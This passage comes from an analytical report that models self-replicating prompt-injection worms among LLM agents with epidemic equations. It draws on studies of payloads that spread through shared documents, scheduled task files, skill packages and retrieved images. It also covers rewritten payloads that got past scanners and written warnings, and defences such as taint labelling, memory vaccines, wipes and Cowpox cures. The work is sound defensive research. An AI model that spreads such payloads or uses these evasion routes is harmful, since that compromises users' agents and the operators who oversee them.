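In the basic SIRI model, every recovered individual eventually relapses. Bhat, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) give the model's equations in *Mean-Field and Pairwise Approaches for the SIRI Model on Poisson Networks* and warn that β/γ is not its reproduction number. Because of these relapses, the infected share tends to ρ/(ρ + γ) for any transmission rate above zero (calculated here). If operators take 10 days to clean an agent and it relapses after 30, a quarter of the agents are infected in the long run.

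A more realistic model lets some cleaning succeed. *Structures of the Basic Reproduction Number $R_0$ Across Compartmental Disease Models* (Qu and Ashwath, 2026) derives the formula in the table by adding up the infections from each episode. An infected agent infects λk others before its first cleaning. With probability p it has a second episode and infects λk more, with probability p² a third, and so on. The sum, R0, is λk/(1 − p). A payload can therefore spread even when each episode causes less than one new infection. For example, if λk = 0.6 and p = 0.5, R0 is 1.2.

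A failed cleaning has the same effect as an immediate relapse. If operators relied on agents to clean themselves and 13.7% of attempts failed, as in *MemSecBench*, R0 would rise by about 16%. That would raise a payload's R0 from 0.9, below the threshold of 1, to 1.04 (calculated here).

The formula assumes that p is the same at every cleaning. Contaminated backups would violate this assumption, because an agent with a bad backup relapses every time its operator restores it from that backup. Such an agent is better modeled as staying infected until someone replaces the backup.

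### Shared documents as a reservoir

The best evidence on reservoirs comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where assistants are linked only by the documents their users exchange. The main test used 36 simulated workflows, each with 3 to 12 people and their assistants, over 10 to 20 time steps. At the start, one document carried the payload. That document infected at least one assistant in 78–100% of runs, depending on the language model. On average, the attacker's goal reached 38% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

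The researchers also ran three larger workflows, each with 30 assistants, up to 60 steps and three poisoned documents. The goal reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, as mentioned earlier, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 90–100% with the other two models. Nearly all of these assistants also kept the instruction to pass it on.

Documents kept infecting readers long after their authors had stopped working on them. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Those assistants and the ones infected through them accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, a chain of infection stalled for 23 steps and then resumed because its documents were still in circulation. Elsewhere, the first assistant to read a poisoned document resisted it, but three later readers caught the payload, and their lines of infection accounted for 25 of that run's 28 infections.

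These results support a reservoir term but not a single decay rate ξ. The median infection came 3 steps after its source document was written. If documents lost their infectiousness at a constant rate with that median, only about one infection in 13,000 would come 41 or more steps after writing (calculated here), and the larger runs had 318 infected assistants in total. A model with two kinds of document, many that are read only briefly and a few that stay in use for a long time, would probably fit better.

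*Share-Borne AI Virus* concludes that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next infected document can reinfect it. This is an inference, since no run reset an assistant and exposed it again. Infected assistants showed no measurable loss of the payload from memory over as many as 15 steps, so the experiment followed an SI model. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps of the larger runs went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but without recovery, that average depends partly on how long the simulation lasted. Regular resets would presumably lower the average.

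Still, the inference is plausible. Of the documents that clean assistants read, 18–55% were infected, depending on the model. Assistants that read an infected document acquired the goal in 69–100% of cases. If a wiped assistant responds like a new one, it would catch the payload again after reading about two to eight documents on average (calculated here). Researchers could easily test this by wiping half the infected assistants midway through a run.

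These results also depend on the attacker's service that restored the payload at each hop. Without it, and with a different model, the payload fully infected 21% of assistants. In 62% of runs, the first document fully infected no assistants. When the payload did start to spread, it faded at later hops mainly because infected assistants left it out of what they wrote. Shutting down such a service would therefore reduce the flow of new infected documents, but existing ones would remain.

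### Files and tasks that bring the payload back

A payload can also return through content the agent reads automatically. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang analysed the source code of three agent platforms and found 31 files or other stores that an agent can write to and whose contents later reach the model. The contents of 26 of these enter the model's context as if a user had typed them.

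Zha and Wang's attack used the scheduled task file, which the platform reads at regular intervals to check whether the agent has work to do. After one message, the payload passed through three agents in a row on each platform, and also across platforms, with no further human action. Zha and Wang record whether each stage succeeded but give no transmission rates, and they didn't test a wipe.

In one of their tests, disabling messaging stopped the payload from reaching other agents but left it in the agent's files, while disabling file writing stopped it from persisting but not from spreading. An operator who clears an agent's memory but misses the task file should therefore expect a relapse the next time the agent is scheduled to read that file. In the relapse equation, ρ would be roughly how often the agent reads the file, so the agent could be infected again within minutes or hours.

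Zha and Wang also propose a defence, RTW-A, that controls re-entry instead of deleting the payload. The software that runs the agent adds a label to any file containing outside text, or text that the model wrote after reading outside text. It does not load a labelled file into the model's context while the agent can still take high-risk actions, such as messaging other agents or changing files that load automatically. When the agent has to read something new from outside, such as an email, the software allows it but then restricts high-risk actions until a context reset or an external check.

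Their theorem states that, under this defence, no attacker-controlled text can complete the sequence of being written to a file, read back into the model's context and used to drive a high-risk action. The proof considers two cases:

- If the text comes back from a file, the earlier write has already caused the software to label that file, so the software blocks the reading.
- If the text comes directly from outside, the agent reads it, but the software blocks the high-risk action that would store it or pass it on.

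The theorem assumes that the software detects every relevant read and action, and that labels stay with a file across sessions even if its name changes. It also assumes that the system can distinguish verified clean files from outside ones at the start. The model must not be able to remove labels, and everything it writes after reading untrusted text must count as untrusted.

If all this holds, the transmission rate β is zero for payloads of this kind. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the payload leaves the files, so the defence prevents transmission without curing infected agents. A careless wipe could also break the theorem's assumptions. If an operator restores a file from a backup that has lost its label, or accepts an infected backup as the verified clean version, the payload returns unlabelled.

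The proof also assumes that the software refuses every high-risk action after the agent reads untrusted content, but the policy allows such actions if the user approves them. If a user approves an infected message, the theorem no longer applies. In tests on one of the three platforms, the defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They haven't yet published measurements of how much it slows the agent down.

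### A wipe can delete immunity

Agents often store warnings and lessons from earlier attacks in the same files as the payload. In one *MemSecBench* case, OpenClaw saved a planted data-sharing rule in its memory file as "Rule 6", presumably after five legitimate rules. Restoring the default file would delete all of these rules. If one of the legitimate rules was a warning that protected the agent, deleting it would move the agent back to S.

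Selective cleaning reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The agents in *MemSecBench* kept every memory they were supposed to keep in 62.5% of cases, and in 56.1% of cases they did so while also removing the malicious content. In about 35% of the successful removals, the agent lost at least one memory it needed (calculated here). Chen and colleagues tested ordinary facts and preferences, not security warnings.

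Warnings may be at greater risk because, like payloads, they tell the agent what to do in future sessions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes a classifier that caught nearly all the injected instructions in memory but also flagged all 24 memory lists to which the researchers had added legitimate instructions. When they instead asked it whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only 4 of the 24. But a useful warning may well come from another agent or a security team, so the classifier could still flag it.

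Routine wipes of every agent, infected or not, therefore end infections sooner but also end immunity. In the equations they act like the turnover of agents in the first section, because a wiped agent is as susceptible as a new one. If routine wipes reach each agent at rate v, R0 = βk/(γ + v), and the same formula gives a long-run infected share of (1 − 1/R0)·v/(γ + v).

Suppose an infected agent infects four others before operators find and clean it, which takes 30 days on average. Suppose also that the operators leave a permanently effective warning in its memory. The table shows what happens if they also wipe agents at random times (all values calculated here).

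| Average time between routine wipes | R0 | Infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No routine wipes | 4 | 0% |
| 300 days | 3.6 | 7% |
| 30 days | 2 | 25% |
| 15 days | 1.3 | 17% |
| 10 days | 1 | 0% |

Without routine wipes, this is an SIR outbreak, which infects most agents once and then ends. Occasional wipes turn it into SIRS, and the infection persists. Wipes bring the infection down to the threshold only if they happen at least every 10 days. An operator who starts with monthly wipes could therefore make the long-run problem worse, unless the warnings are stored where wipes don't erase them. If the warnings never worked, more frequent wipes always help.

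### Wiping every agent at once

In the SIS model, reinfection stops if the operator wipes every agent at the same moment, because with no infected agents there are no new infections and i stays at zero. The same number of wipes spread over time achieves much less. Spread-out wipes only set the recovery rate γ, and at R0 = 2 they leave half the agents infected indefinitely.

The argument fails if a reservoir survives. Immediately after the wipe, i is zero but w isn't, so the term b·s·w starts producing infections again. In the earlier example, R0 is 2, half of transmission goes through documents, and contamination lasts ten times as long as an infection. If an operator wipes 100 agents but leaves the documents alone, the agents would have to avoid those documents for about 62 infection periods (calculated here) before the documents would be expected to cause fewer than one new infection. If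 an infection lasts a day, that is about two months. Unread emails and queued messages are reservoirs too, though they are usually easier to clear.

Missed copies inside agents cause a similar problem. Suppose that 50 agents out of 100 are infected, that R0 is 2, and that the operator asks all of them to clean themselves at once. At the average success rate in *MemSecBench*, about seven would stay infected. The chance that the infection then dies out without a new outbreak is only about 3% (calculated here). A full reset to default files should do better, but it would also erase everything useful in memory. Restoring every agent from one shared backup could do far worse, because a backup made after the payload arrived would infect the agents that had been clean.

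A simultaneous wipe should therefore include the shared documents, or at least keep agents from reading them until someone has checked them. Starting with the most widely read documents may be practical. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the most infectious 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions, and each of the three assistants that infected the most others was the most widely read in its run.

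## Can an agent become immune, and how long does immunity last?

A cleaned agent belongs in the R state only if it can't catch the payload again. This happens through removal, when operators shut the agent down or isolate it, or through immunity, when that particular payload no longer infects it, however often it arrives. A partially protected agent is less likely to be infected by each exposure but can still be infected, so it stays in S, with a lower transmission rate β.

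### Removed agents and immune agents

The SIR equations treat removal and immunity alike, but their effects on a network can differ. An immune agent still receives messages, so some of an infected agent's contacts can't spread the exploit. Suppose R0 is 1.5 and half of the agents are immune. An infected agent then infects 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If operators had shut those agents down instead, and the remaining agents had redirected the lost messages to each other, an infected agent would still infect 1.5 others on average. SIR therefore describes removal well only if nothing replaces the lost contacts or the removed agents.

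Immunity is also specific to the payload. In simulated coding teams, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents running GPT-5.4 were immune to a payload promoting AI supremacy. In the virus chain, GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to payloads that asked for a concrete action. A forecast covering both kinds of payload would need a separate R state for each.

An agent's circumstances can provide partial protection. Infection rates in the virus chain fell substantially when the prompt presented the contact as part of a social network, because agents trusted the messages less. Giving agents coding tasks also reduced spread, mainly by distracting infected agents. Both effects lower β and would disappear if the circumstances changed.

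### All-or-nothing and leaky protection

A warning that halves infections could work in two ways. If it is all-or-nothing, half of the agents resist every exposure and the other half get no protection. If it is leaky, every agent is half as likely to be infected at each exposure.

Suppose R0 is 4 without the warning. With either kind of protection, the first infected agent infects 2 others instead of 4, but the outcomes then differ (calculated here).

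| | No warning | All-or-nothing | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS: infected in the long run | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| SIR: ever infected | 98% | 40% | 80% |

Leaky protection does worse because an agent that encounters the payload often enough will probably become infected. A test can distinguish the two kinds of protection only if it exposes each agent repeatedly.

*AgentWorm* reports such a comparison for five models without added protection. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target. If resistance were all-or-nothing, the extra attempts would add nothing. If it were purely leaky, each attempt would succeed as often as the first, which would give the results in the last column, calculated for this report.

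| Model | Infected at first attempt | Infected within three attempts | Expected if purely leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

All five models fall between the two extremes, and GLM-5 is closest to all-or-nothing. This is partly because the figures average over different attacks. GLM-5 accepted the payload from skill packages in 90% of trials, but from web pages and direct messages in only 39%. Averaging doesn't fully explain the result, because if attempts were independent within each combination of route and harmful instruction, GLM-5's first-attempt rate would have been about 28% (calculated here).

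A forecast for agents like these could treat a share of them as immune (R) and give the rest a lower transmission rate (β). Estimating the immune share would require more than three attempts per agent.

### Do written warnings make agents immune?

The two main experiments had conflicting results. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to the agent's default personality file. In it, they warned the agent that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and told it to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. None of the four action payloads spread among agents with this warning.

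They then tried to defeat the warning with an automated search that rewrote the payloads over 15 generations. The search had access to full transcripts of the failed attempts and tested more than 150 versions on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond one hop. The best rewrite of one payload, which used much subtler language about spreading, infected the next agent about 5% of the time. In rare cases an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on, which made that agent a dead-end host.

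*AgentWorm* tested three levels of written rules, taken from what OpenClaw users already recommend to each other. Each level added to the one before. The table shows how often the attack succeeded across four models.

| Rules in the agent's files | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
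| Treat outside text as data, not instructions | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Never change configuration files at an outsider's request | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Each level of rules had 60 trials, so the difference between 55% and 53% is one trial. *AgentWorm* offers an explanation for the rise from 65% to 75% for skill packages, but that rise is from 13 to 15 successes out of 20 and could easily be chance. The drop to 37% is large enough to take seriously.

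Even the strictest rules left β at about 57% of its original value. *AgentWorm*'s SIS forecast assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Under those assumptions, the strictest rules would lower the endemic level from about 96% to 95%. Getting below the epidemic threshold would require a success rate of about 1% (both calculated here).

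The single paragraph most likely did so much better than the three levels of rules because it named the feature that all the payloads in its test shared, a request to pass something on. *AgentWorm*'s rules concerned untrusted sources and configuration files, and a payload that looks like a routine setup step may not seem to fall under either.

A warning's effect may also depend on where the payload is. In the virus chain, the warning was in the system prompt and the payload arrived in a message from a stranger. *AgentWorm* found that its rules usually failed when the model read a rule and the payload in the same configuration file. The model gave them equal authority and followed the more concrete one, usually the payload. A warning may therefore be much better at preventing an infection than at ending one.

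The attacks and models also differed. The warning in the virus chain was never tested against a skill package, the route that succeeded most often against *AgentWorm*'s rules, and the automated search did not target any of *AgentWorm*'s four models. Testing the successful paragraph on the *AgentWorm* set-up would help separate these explanations. Until then, it is reasonable to assume near-total immunity only for payloads that openly ask to be passed on, and only for models that have passed a similar test.

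The sandbox described earlier reduced *AgentWorm*'s success rate to zero because it discards file changes regardless of the model's output. While the sandbox is on, the agent is immune to any payload that has to survive in its configuration file. A payload could still spread within a single session.

### Vaccines in memory

A defender can also store protection as a memory. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated chemical research facility run by seven agents, where one compromised agent could spread malicious instructions to the others. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a "passive vaccine" gave each agent a made-up memory of safely refusing such an instruction, while an "active vaccine" gave it a memory of also warning its colleagues.

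The facility avoided an explosion in 76.7% of cases without a vaccine, 83.3% with the passive vaccine and 90.0% with the active one. The passive vaccine therefore reduced failures by about 29% and the active one by about 57% (calculated here). These figures are outcomes for the whole facility, so they can't be read directly as changes in β. A single memory also leaves substantial risk, so the vaccines seem closer to partial protection than to immunity.

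Vaccinated agents accepted unusual but harmless requests about as often as unvaccinated ones (87.5% and 87.6%, compared with 87.1%), but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn of a potential trade-off between security and cooperation across the defences they studied. An agent that refused every unfamiliar request would resist the payload but be of little use.

### Cures that spread

In the virus chain, a warned agent sometimes persuaded an infected partner to clean its own file. One agent cured this way also wrote a note in its personality file that described the attack and advised scepticism towards similar instructions. That would move it from infected (I) to recovered (R). If the cured agent can warn others, immunity also spreads by contact.

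*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against the infectious images described in *Agent Smith*, which spread because agents retrieve them from their albums more readily than ordinary images. A few defending agents inspect their own conversations for harmful output. When they find some, they create a harmless image that agents retrieve even more readily in the same circumstances. Agents then pass on this cure instead of the infectious image.

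In tests with 128 agents, Wu and colleagues used only four as defenders. Without the cure, infection reached at least 99% of agents, and 94–99% were still infected at round 50. With the cure, infection peaked at 55–78% and fell to 3% or less by round 50. The cure came too late to prevent most infections, since 84–92% of agents had been infected at least once by round 32. Using 16 defenders lowered the peak to nearly 40%, because one of them was likely to encounter the infectious image sooner.

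Cowpox doesn't fit standard SIRS, because recovery speeds up as more agents carry the cure. Let ε be the probability that an image sent by an agent with the cure cures an infected agent, and η the probability that an image sent by an infected agent infects one with the cure. Wu and colleagues prove that infection tends to zero if ε exceeds η.

The reason is easiest to see once every agent has one image or the other. Each agent sends images in half of the rounds, so

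change in i = −½(ε − η)·i·r,

where r is the share of agents with the cure. This is negative whenever ε is greater than η, so the cure gradually displaces the infection.

The proof leaves out forgetting, but real albums have limited space. Wu and colleagues describe agents as only temporarily immune, until the cure drops out of the album. When they used smaller albums, peak infection was lower because agents forgot the infectious image sooner, but more agents were infected at some point because they also forgot the cure. That count includes each agent only once, so reinfections can't explain the increase. If forgetting the cure explains it, some agents must have received the cure before their first infection and then lost it.

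A cure that copies itself also carries risks. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), which proposes a network for distributing vaccines among agents, warns that compromised agents could distribute malicious vaccines. Accepting protective instructions from unfamiliar agents therefore gives an infection another way to spread. Cowpox has been tested in only one simulated environment, and Wu and colleagues note that other systems would need a modified version.

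### Model updates change β for many agents at once

When a developer releases a more resistant model, every agent that switches to it immediately becomes harder to infect. An epidemic model should treat this as a drop in β. The switch doesn't necessarily move infected agents from I to R, because the payload is still in their files. They stay infected unless someone cleans those files or the new model rejects the payload.

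The clearest evidence of such drops comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models with prompt injections (instructions hidden in or disguised as ordinary text). OpenAI trained the attacker alongside defending models, rewarding it for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

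One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. For a self-replicating payload with that success rate, R0 would reach 1 only if an infected agent contacted about 2,000 others before its infection ended (calculated here).

That figure shouldn't be used directly in a forecast, because GPT-5.6 had trained against this attacker, and because a payload in an email or shared file is usually an indirect injection, meaning it comes from third-party content. On several benchmarks for indirect attacks, OpenAI reports only that its latest models score above 97%. At a 3% failure rate, the threshold would be about 33 contacts, which a busy agent could easily exceed in a day.

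The share of agents that update also matters. Suppose R0 is 5 and the new model is infected about a tenth as often as the old one, roughly the improvement in OpenAI's example. If every agent updates, R0 falls to about 0.5. If a fifth of them stay on the old model, R0 is 1.4 and the payload can still spread. Nearly 90% of agents would have to update to bring R0 below 1 (all calculated here).

According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI found self-replicating injections in its own training environments in June 2026 and published its account, *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, on September 25. In simulations, agents copied the injection into emails, files and Slack messages. The published examples show an agent reproducing the text, but not a chain of agents infecting each other. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools.

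OpenAI now includes self-replication among the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report that quotes the post, adds that the company expects future models to be more robust because they will have seen such injections. The earlier results make this expectation sensible, but it has not yet been confirmed by a measured reduction in β.

OpenAI's results show no case of an update bringing back an old weakness. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release, although these rates are averages and could hide an individual attack that became more effective. *AgentWorm* cites a user report that one security setting in the agent platform OpenClaw had no effect in a March 2026 release, but doesn't establish whether the setting had worked before. Another OpenClaw user downgraded, giving up the protection of command approval because it took 20–30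 minutes a day.

### How agents lose immunity

**Losing the protective text** comes closest to the SIRS assumption that each agent loses immunity independently at rate ω. An agent might overwrite a warning while tidying its files, or an operator might delete it when wiping the agent's memory. *Agent-Native Immune System* includes loss of immunity in its epidemic model and attributes it to memory drift or an overfull context window. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit memory systems that keep entries they score as important and let others decay. The attacker could write a payload that scores highly while the security rules fade. Neither paper measures how often agents lose protective text.

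**Swapping the model** can remove immunity from many agents at once. As described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread even payloads in its own system prompt. If an operator moved a fleet from that model to a more susceptible one, every agent that relied on the model's resistance would return to S. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect. *Agent-Native Immune System* warns that vaccines stored as small sets of additional model weights may stop working as developers fine-tune the underlying model.

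SIRS would misrepresent a swap even with the right average duration of immunity. With R0 = 2 and immunity that lasts nine times as long as infection, it predicts a steady infected share of about 5%. But if every agent loses its immunity on the same day, a single new introduction has about a 50% chance of starting an outbreak that reaches 80% of the fleet (assuming agents become immune again after infection). There might be no infection for most of the time between swaps.

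**Adaptation by attackers** leaves the protection in place but makes it less relevant. In *AgentWorm*, the security scanner on Hermes Agent blocked the original payloads in every attempt, but when the researchers rewrote them, all three new versions passed without a warning. The scanner would still have blocked the originals.

The warning paragraph from the virus chain could fail in a similar way. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the warning works because their payloads had to include an explicit request to be passed on. In OpenAI's simplest email example, the injection presented the copying as a routine office requirement. An agent watching for self-spreading ideas might not recognise this as one, although nobody appears to have tested the warning against it.

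### Why adaptation resembles a new strain

In an SIRS model, agents gradually lose their immunity and can catch the same infection again. If the rate of loss, ω, is constant at once per year, about 0.3% of immune agents become susceptible again each day. But a successfully rewritten payload can get past every agent with the same protection on the day it appears, even though those agents still block the old payload, much as a new strain of influenza escapes immunity to the previous one.

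Let x be the share of exposures to the new version that the old protection still blocks. If a share r of agents has that protection and everyone else is susceptible, an infected agent initially infects

R0·(1 − x·r)

others. Suppose R0 is 4 and 90% of agents are protected. The original payload then has an effective reproduction number of 0.4 and dies out. If the protection blocks half of exposures to a rewritten version, that version has an effective reproduction number of 2.2 and can spread. Stopping it would require the old protection to block at least 83% of exposures (all calculated here).

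Wu and colleagues observed partial protection of this kind. At round 65, after the cure had spread, they released a new infectious image optimised to be retrieved more readily than the cure. This caused a second outbreak with a much lower peak than the first. They argue that the defender has a lasting advantage, because an attacker's image must both outrank the cure in retrieval and cause harmful output, while a cure only has to outrank the attacker's image. They conclude that every infectious image has a cure.

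That conclusion is about whether a cure exists, not how soon it arrives. The defending agents create one only after they detect the new image, so each successful variant can still cause a wave of infections before the cure spreads. A payload that spreads without producing harmful output would also avoid the constraint the argument relies on.

OpenAI's updates also follow a cycle of discovery and response. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using automated attacks to find weaknesses in its browser agent before outsiders could exploit them. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company released a newly trained model after this process uncovered a new class of attacks. The later GPT-Red account also describes new threats that could break existing models, and training that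 then made models more robust to them. An epidemic model of this cycle needs at least two payload variants and a delay before each defence arrives.

### Is there an estimate of ω?

Cowpox gives a rough value of ω for one artificial system. Agents add an image to their albums in about half of the rounds, so a cure stays in a ten-image album for about 20 rounds unless the agent receives it again. That implies an ω of about 0.05 per round, or 0.1 for a five-image album (calculated here). But SIRS uses a constant rate, which fits even this system poorly. It gives every cure the same chance of being lost, although a new cure is almost certain to survive the next few rounds and one at the end of the queue is about to disappear.

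The other experiments don't provide a rate. OpenAI found that attack success fell across successive models, which gives the size of the drops in β but not how long protection lasts against attackers outside the company. In the search against the warning paragraph, no version spread past one hop in at least 150 tries. If the tries were independent, the chance of success per try was probably below about 2% (calculated here), but they weren't, because each generation built on the last. Converting this limit to a monthly rate would also require knowing how many versions attackers try each month.

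How long a defence lasts depends on attackers' skill as well as their persistence. In one test against GPT-5.1, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. A defence that lasts a year against people might fail within days against an automated attacker. The rate of immunity loss, ω, therefore depends partly on the attackers, and an estimate from one year may be wrong for the next.

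### When protection fades gradually

Immunity that fades gradually leaves more infection than standard SIRS predicts, as El Khalifi and Britton's comparison in the first section showed. This applies to agents if each one's protection fades with the time since it recovered. The table below repeats the comparison for immunity that would total nine infection periods if no reinfection interrupted it (all values calculated for this report).

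| How immunity ends | Infected in the long run, R0 = 2 | Infected in the long run, R0 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, at a random time | 5% | 8% |
| Linear decline | 6% | 13% |
| Exponential decline | 7% | 19% |

Gradual loss of immunity matters more at high R0 because agents are exposed more often, so many catch the payload while still partly protected. Standard SIRS is a reasonable approximation at R0 = 2 but could underestimate infection by more than half at R0 = 5.

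As a filter shared by all agents becomes outdated, every agent becomes more vulnerable at the same time, regardless of whether or when it was infected. This is better modeled as a rising transmission rate β than as a rate of immunity loss ω.

Suppose R0 would be 5 without the filter. The filter initially blocks 95% of exposures, reducing R0 to 0.25, but it loses two percentage points of coverage per month as attackers rewrite the payload. R0 reaches 1 when coverage falls to 80%, after seven and a half months (calculated here). Until then every introduction dies out, so a low incident count would give operators little warning. Regularly testing the filter against new versions of the payload would give them more, so they could update it before coverage reaches 80%.

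## Which models do published studies use, and what would another model forecast?

Most published forecasts for populations of agents use either SIS or a condition for the start of an outbreak that holds whatever happens to agents after they recover. Four studies set out such a model or condition: Gu and colleagues for infectious images, *AgentWorm* for OpenClaw agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues for the virus chain, and Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) for unsafe behaviour that one agent picks up from another. The last paper, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, comes from Tencent's Zhuque Lab.

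| Study | Model | After recovery | Infection spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | SIS | Susceptible at once | β > 2γ |
| *AgentWorm* | SIS | Susceptible at once | ln(1 + peers × success rate) > γ |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Rule for early spread | Not part of the rule | Contacts > 1/p |
| Wu and colleagues (Tencent) | Susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered | No permanent immunity | Spectral radius > 1 |

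### Agent Smith's equation

The *Agent Smith* simulation described earlier pairs agents at random in each chat round, and only the agent that asks the question can pass on the infectious image. Let β be the probability that an infected asker infects a clean answerer, and γ the probability that an infected agent loses the image in a given round. There are half as many pairs as agents, so

change in i = ½β·s·i − γ·i.

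This is the SIS equation from the first section with k = ½. R0 is β/(2γ), and the endemic level is 1 − 2γ/β. The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ, and Gu and colleagues suggest testing any proposed defence against this condition.

The equation also implies that the number of rounds needed to infect a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of the population. If every question transmits and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. In the largest simulation, infection reached almost all of a million agents within 27–31 rounds. To save computation, the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums. By this report's calculation, starting from one album would have added about 14 rounds.

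SIS is a reasonable choice for this system, because an agent that has dropped the image from its album has no protection against storing it again. Cured agents do have some protection. Wu and colleagues added a cured state to the equation for their Cowpox defence, and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) also divides agents into benign, infected and cured. It notes that cured agents haven't returned to normal, because they keep retrieving the cure image while benign agents choose from a varied album. "Recovered" in such a model therefore means only that an agent has stopped spreading the infection.

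### AgentWorm's projection

*AgentWorm* applies SIS to 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. Each infected agent meets five peers per interaction cycle and infects susceptible ones at the success rate measured in laboratory tests, which ranged from 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5. Operators clean a fixed share of infected agents per cycle, and cleaned agents become susceptible again.

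The paper converts these figures into continuous rates:

βk = ln(1 + peers × success rate)

γ = −ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle)

The logarithms preserve the growth over a whole cycle. At a success rate of 0.40, each infected agent infects two more, so the number of infected agents triples before cleaning, and ln 3 is the continuous rate per cycle that produces this tripling. The endemic level is 1 − γ/(βk), as in any SIS model.

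| Share cleaned per cycle | Ratio βk/γ | Endemic level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21–32 | 95–97% |
| 50% | 1.6–2.4 | 37–58% |

The ratio in the middle column is R0 as defined in the first section. The curves in *AgentWorm* are also labeled "R0", but there the label means the number of peers times the success rate, which is 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. That product is the number of new infections per cycle, and it equals R0 only if every infection lasts exactly one cycle. *AgentWorm* uses the label for brevity and gives the threshold ratio separately, but a reader who looks only at the curves could easily mistake the product for R0.

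For example, suppose agents meet one peer per cycle and the success rate is 0.63, the average across models. The product is 0.63, which seems below the threshold. But if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the ratio is 9.5 and about 90% of agents stay infected. The opposite mistake is also possible. For Kimi-K2.5 the product is 2.0 regardless of cleanup, but if operators cleaned 70% of infected agents per cycle, the ratio would be 0.91 and the infection would die out (all calculated here).

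This second case contradicts the paper's conclusion that cleanup frequency alone can't prevent ecosystem-scale compromise. In its equations, cleaning only has to undo one cycle's growth. If the number of infected agents triples each cycle, operators need to clean more than two-thirds of them per cycle. For Minimax-M2.5, they would need to clean about 81% (both figures are calculated here). Few operators could manage that, but it is possible in principle.

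The conclusion does hold if events within a cycle happen in a different order. Suppose operators can't clean an agent until it has met five peers after being infected. Even if they then clean every infected agent at the first opportunity, R0 is 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. At 50% cleanup, R0 is 4 and the endemic level is about 58%, compared with 37% in the published projection (calculated here). Anyone who reuses the projection therefore needs to decide how quickly a new infection can spread and how quickly operators can find it.

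The cleanup rates are assumptions. The paper uses 5% to approximate occasional manual oversight and 50% to represent very attentive operators, but it doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. At 5% cleanup, an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average. That sounds like occasional oversight if a cycle is a day, but if a cycle is an hour, it means operators find an infection within a day on average, which would be unusually good.

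The success rates also need adjusting, in both directions. The 0.40 rate for Kimi-K2.5 counts only trials in which the agent passed on the payload and the harmful instruction also ran. Counting every trial in which the agent passed on the payload gives 55%, which raises the endemic level at 50% cleanup from 37% to 48% (calculated here). On the other hand, the tests allowed up to three attempts per target, each with up to eight conversational turns. *AgentWorm* predicts that real outbreaks will be slower because real channels are busier, people may notice suspicious requests, and platforms may cut off or filter messages.

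### The 1/p rule

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb instead of an equation. If an infected agent transmits the payload with probability p at each meeting, the payload tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others. Each infected agent is expected to infect p times the number of agents it meets, so the rule is the same as the condition R0 > 1.

For the rule to work, the count must include only meetings with susceptible agents that take place before the infected agent recovers. The rule also assumes that p stays the same from one hop to the next. This was roughly true of the action payloads in the virus chain, whose average infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed about level. Because infectiousness depended on which file held the payload, p must be an average over all infected agents, about 0.50 (calculated here).

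The rule applies equally to SIS, SIR and SIRS. But elsewhere in the paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues assume that agents can be reinfected. They warn that once many agents are infected, operators would have to reset most of them at once, or the payload could reinfect the network.

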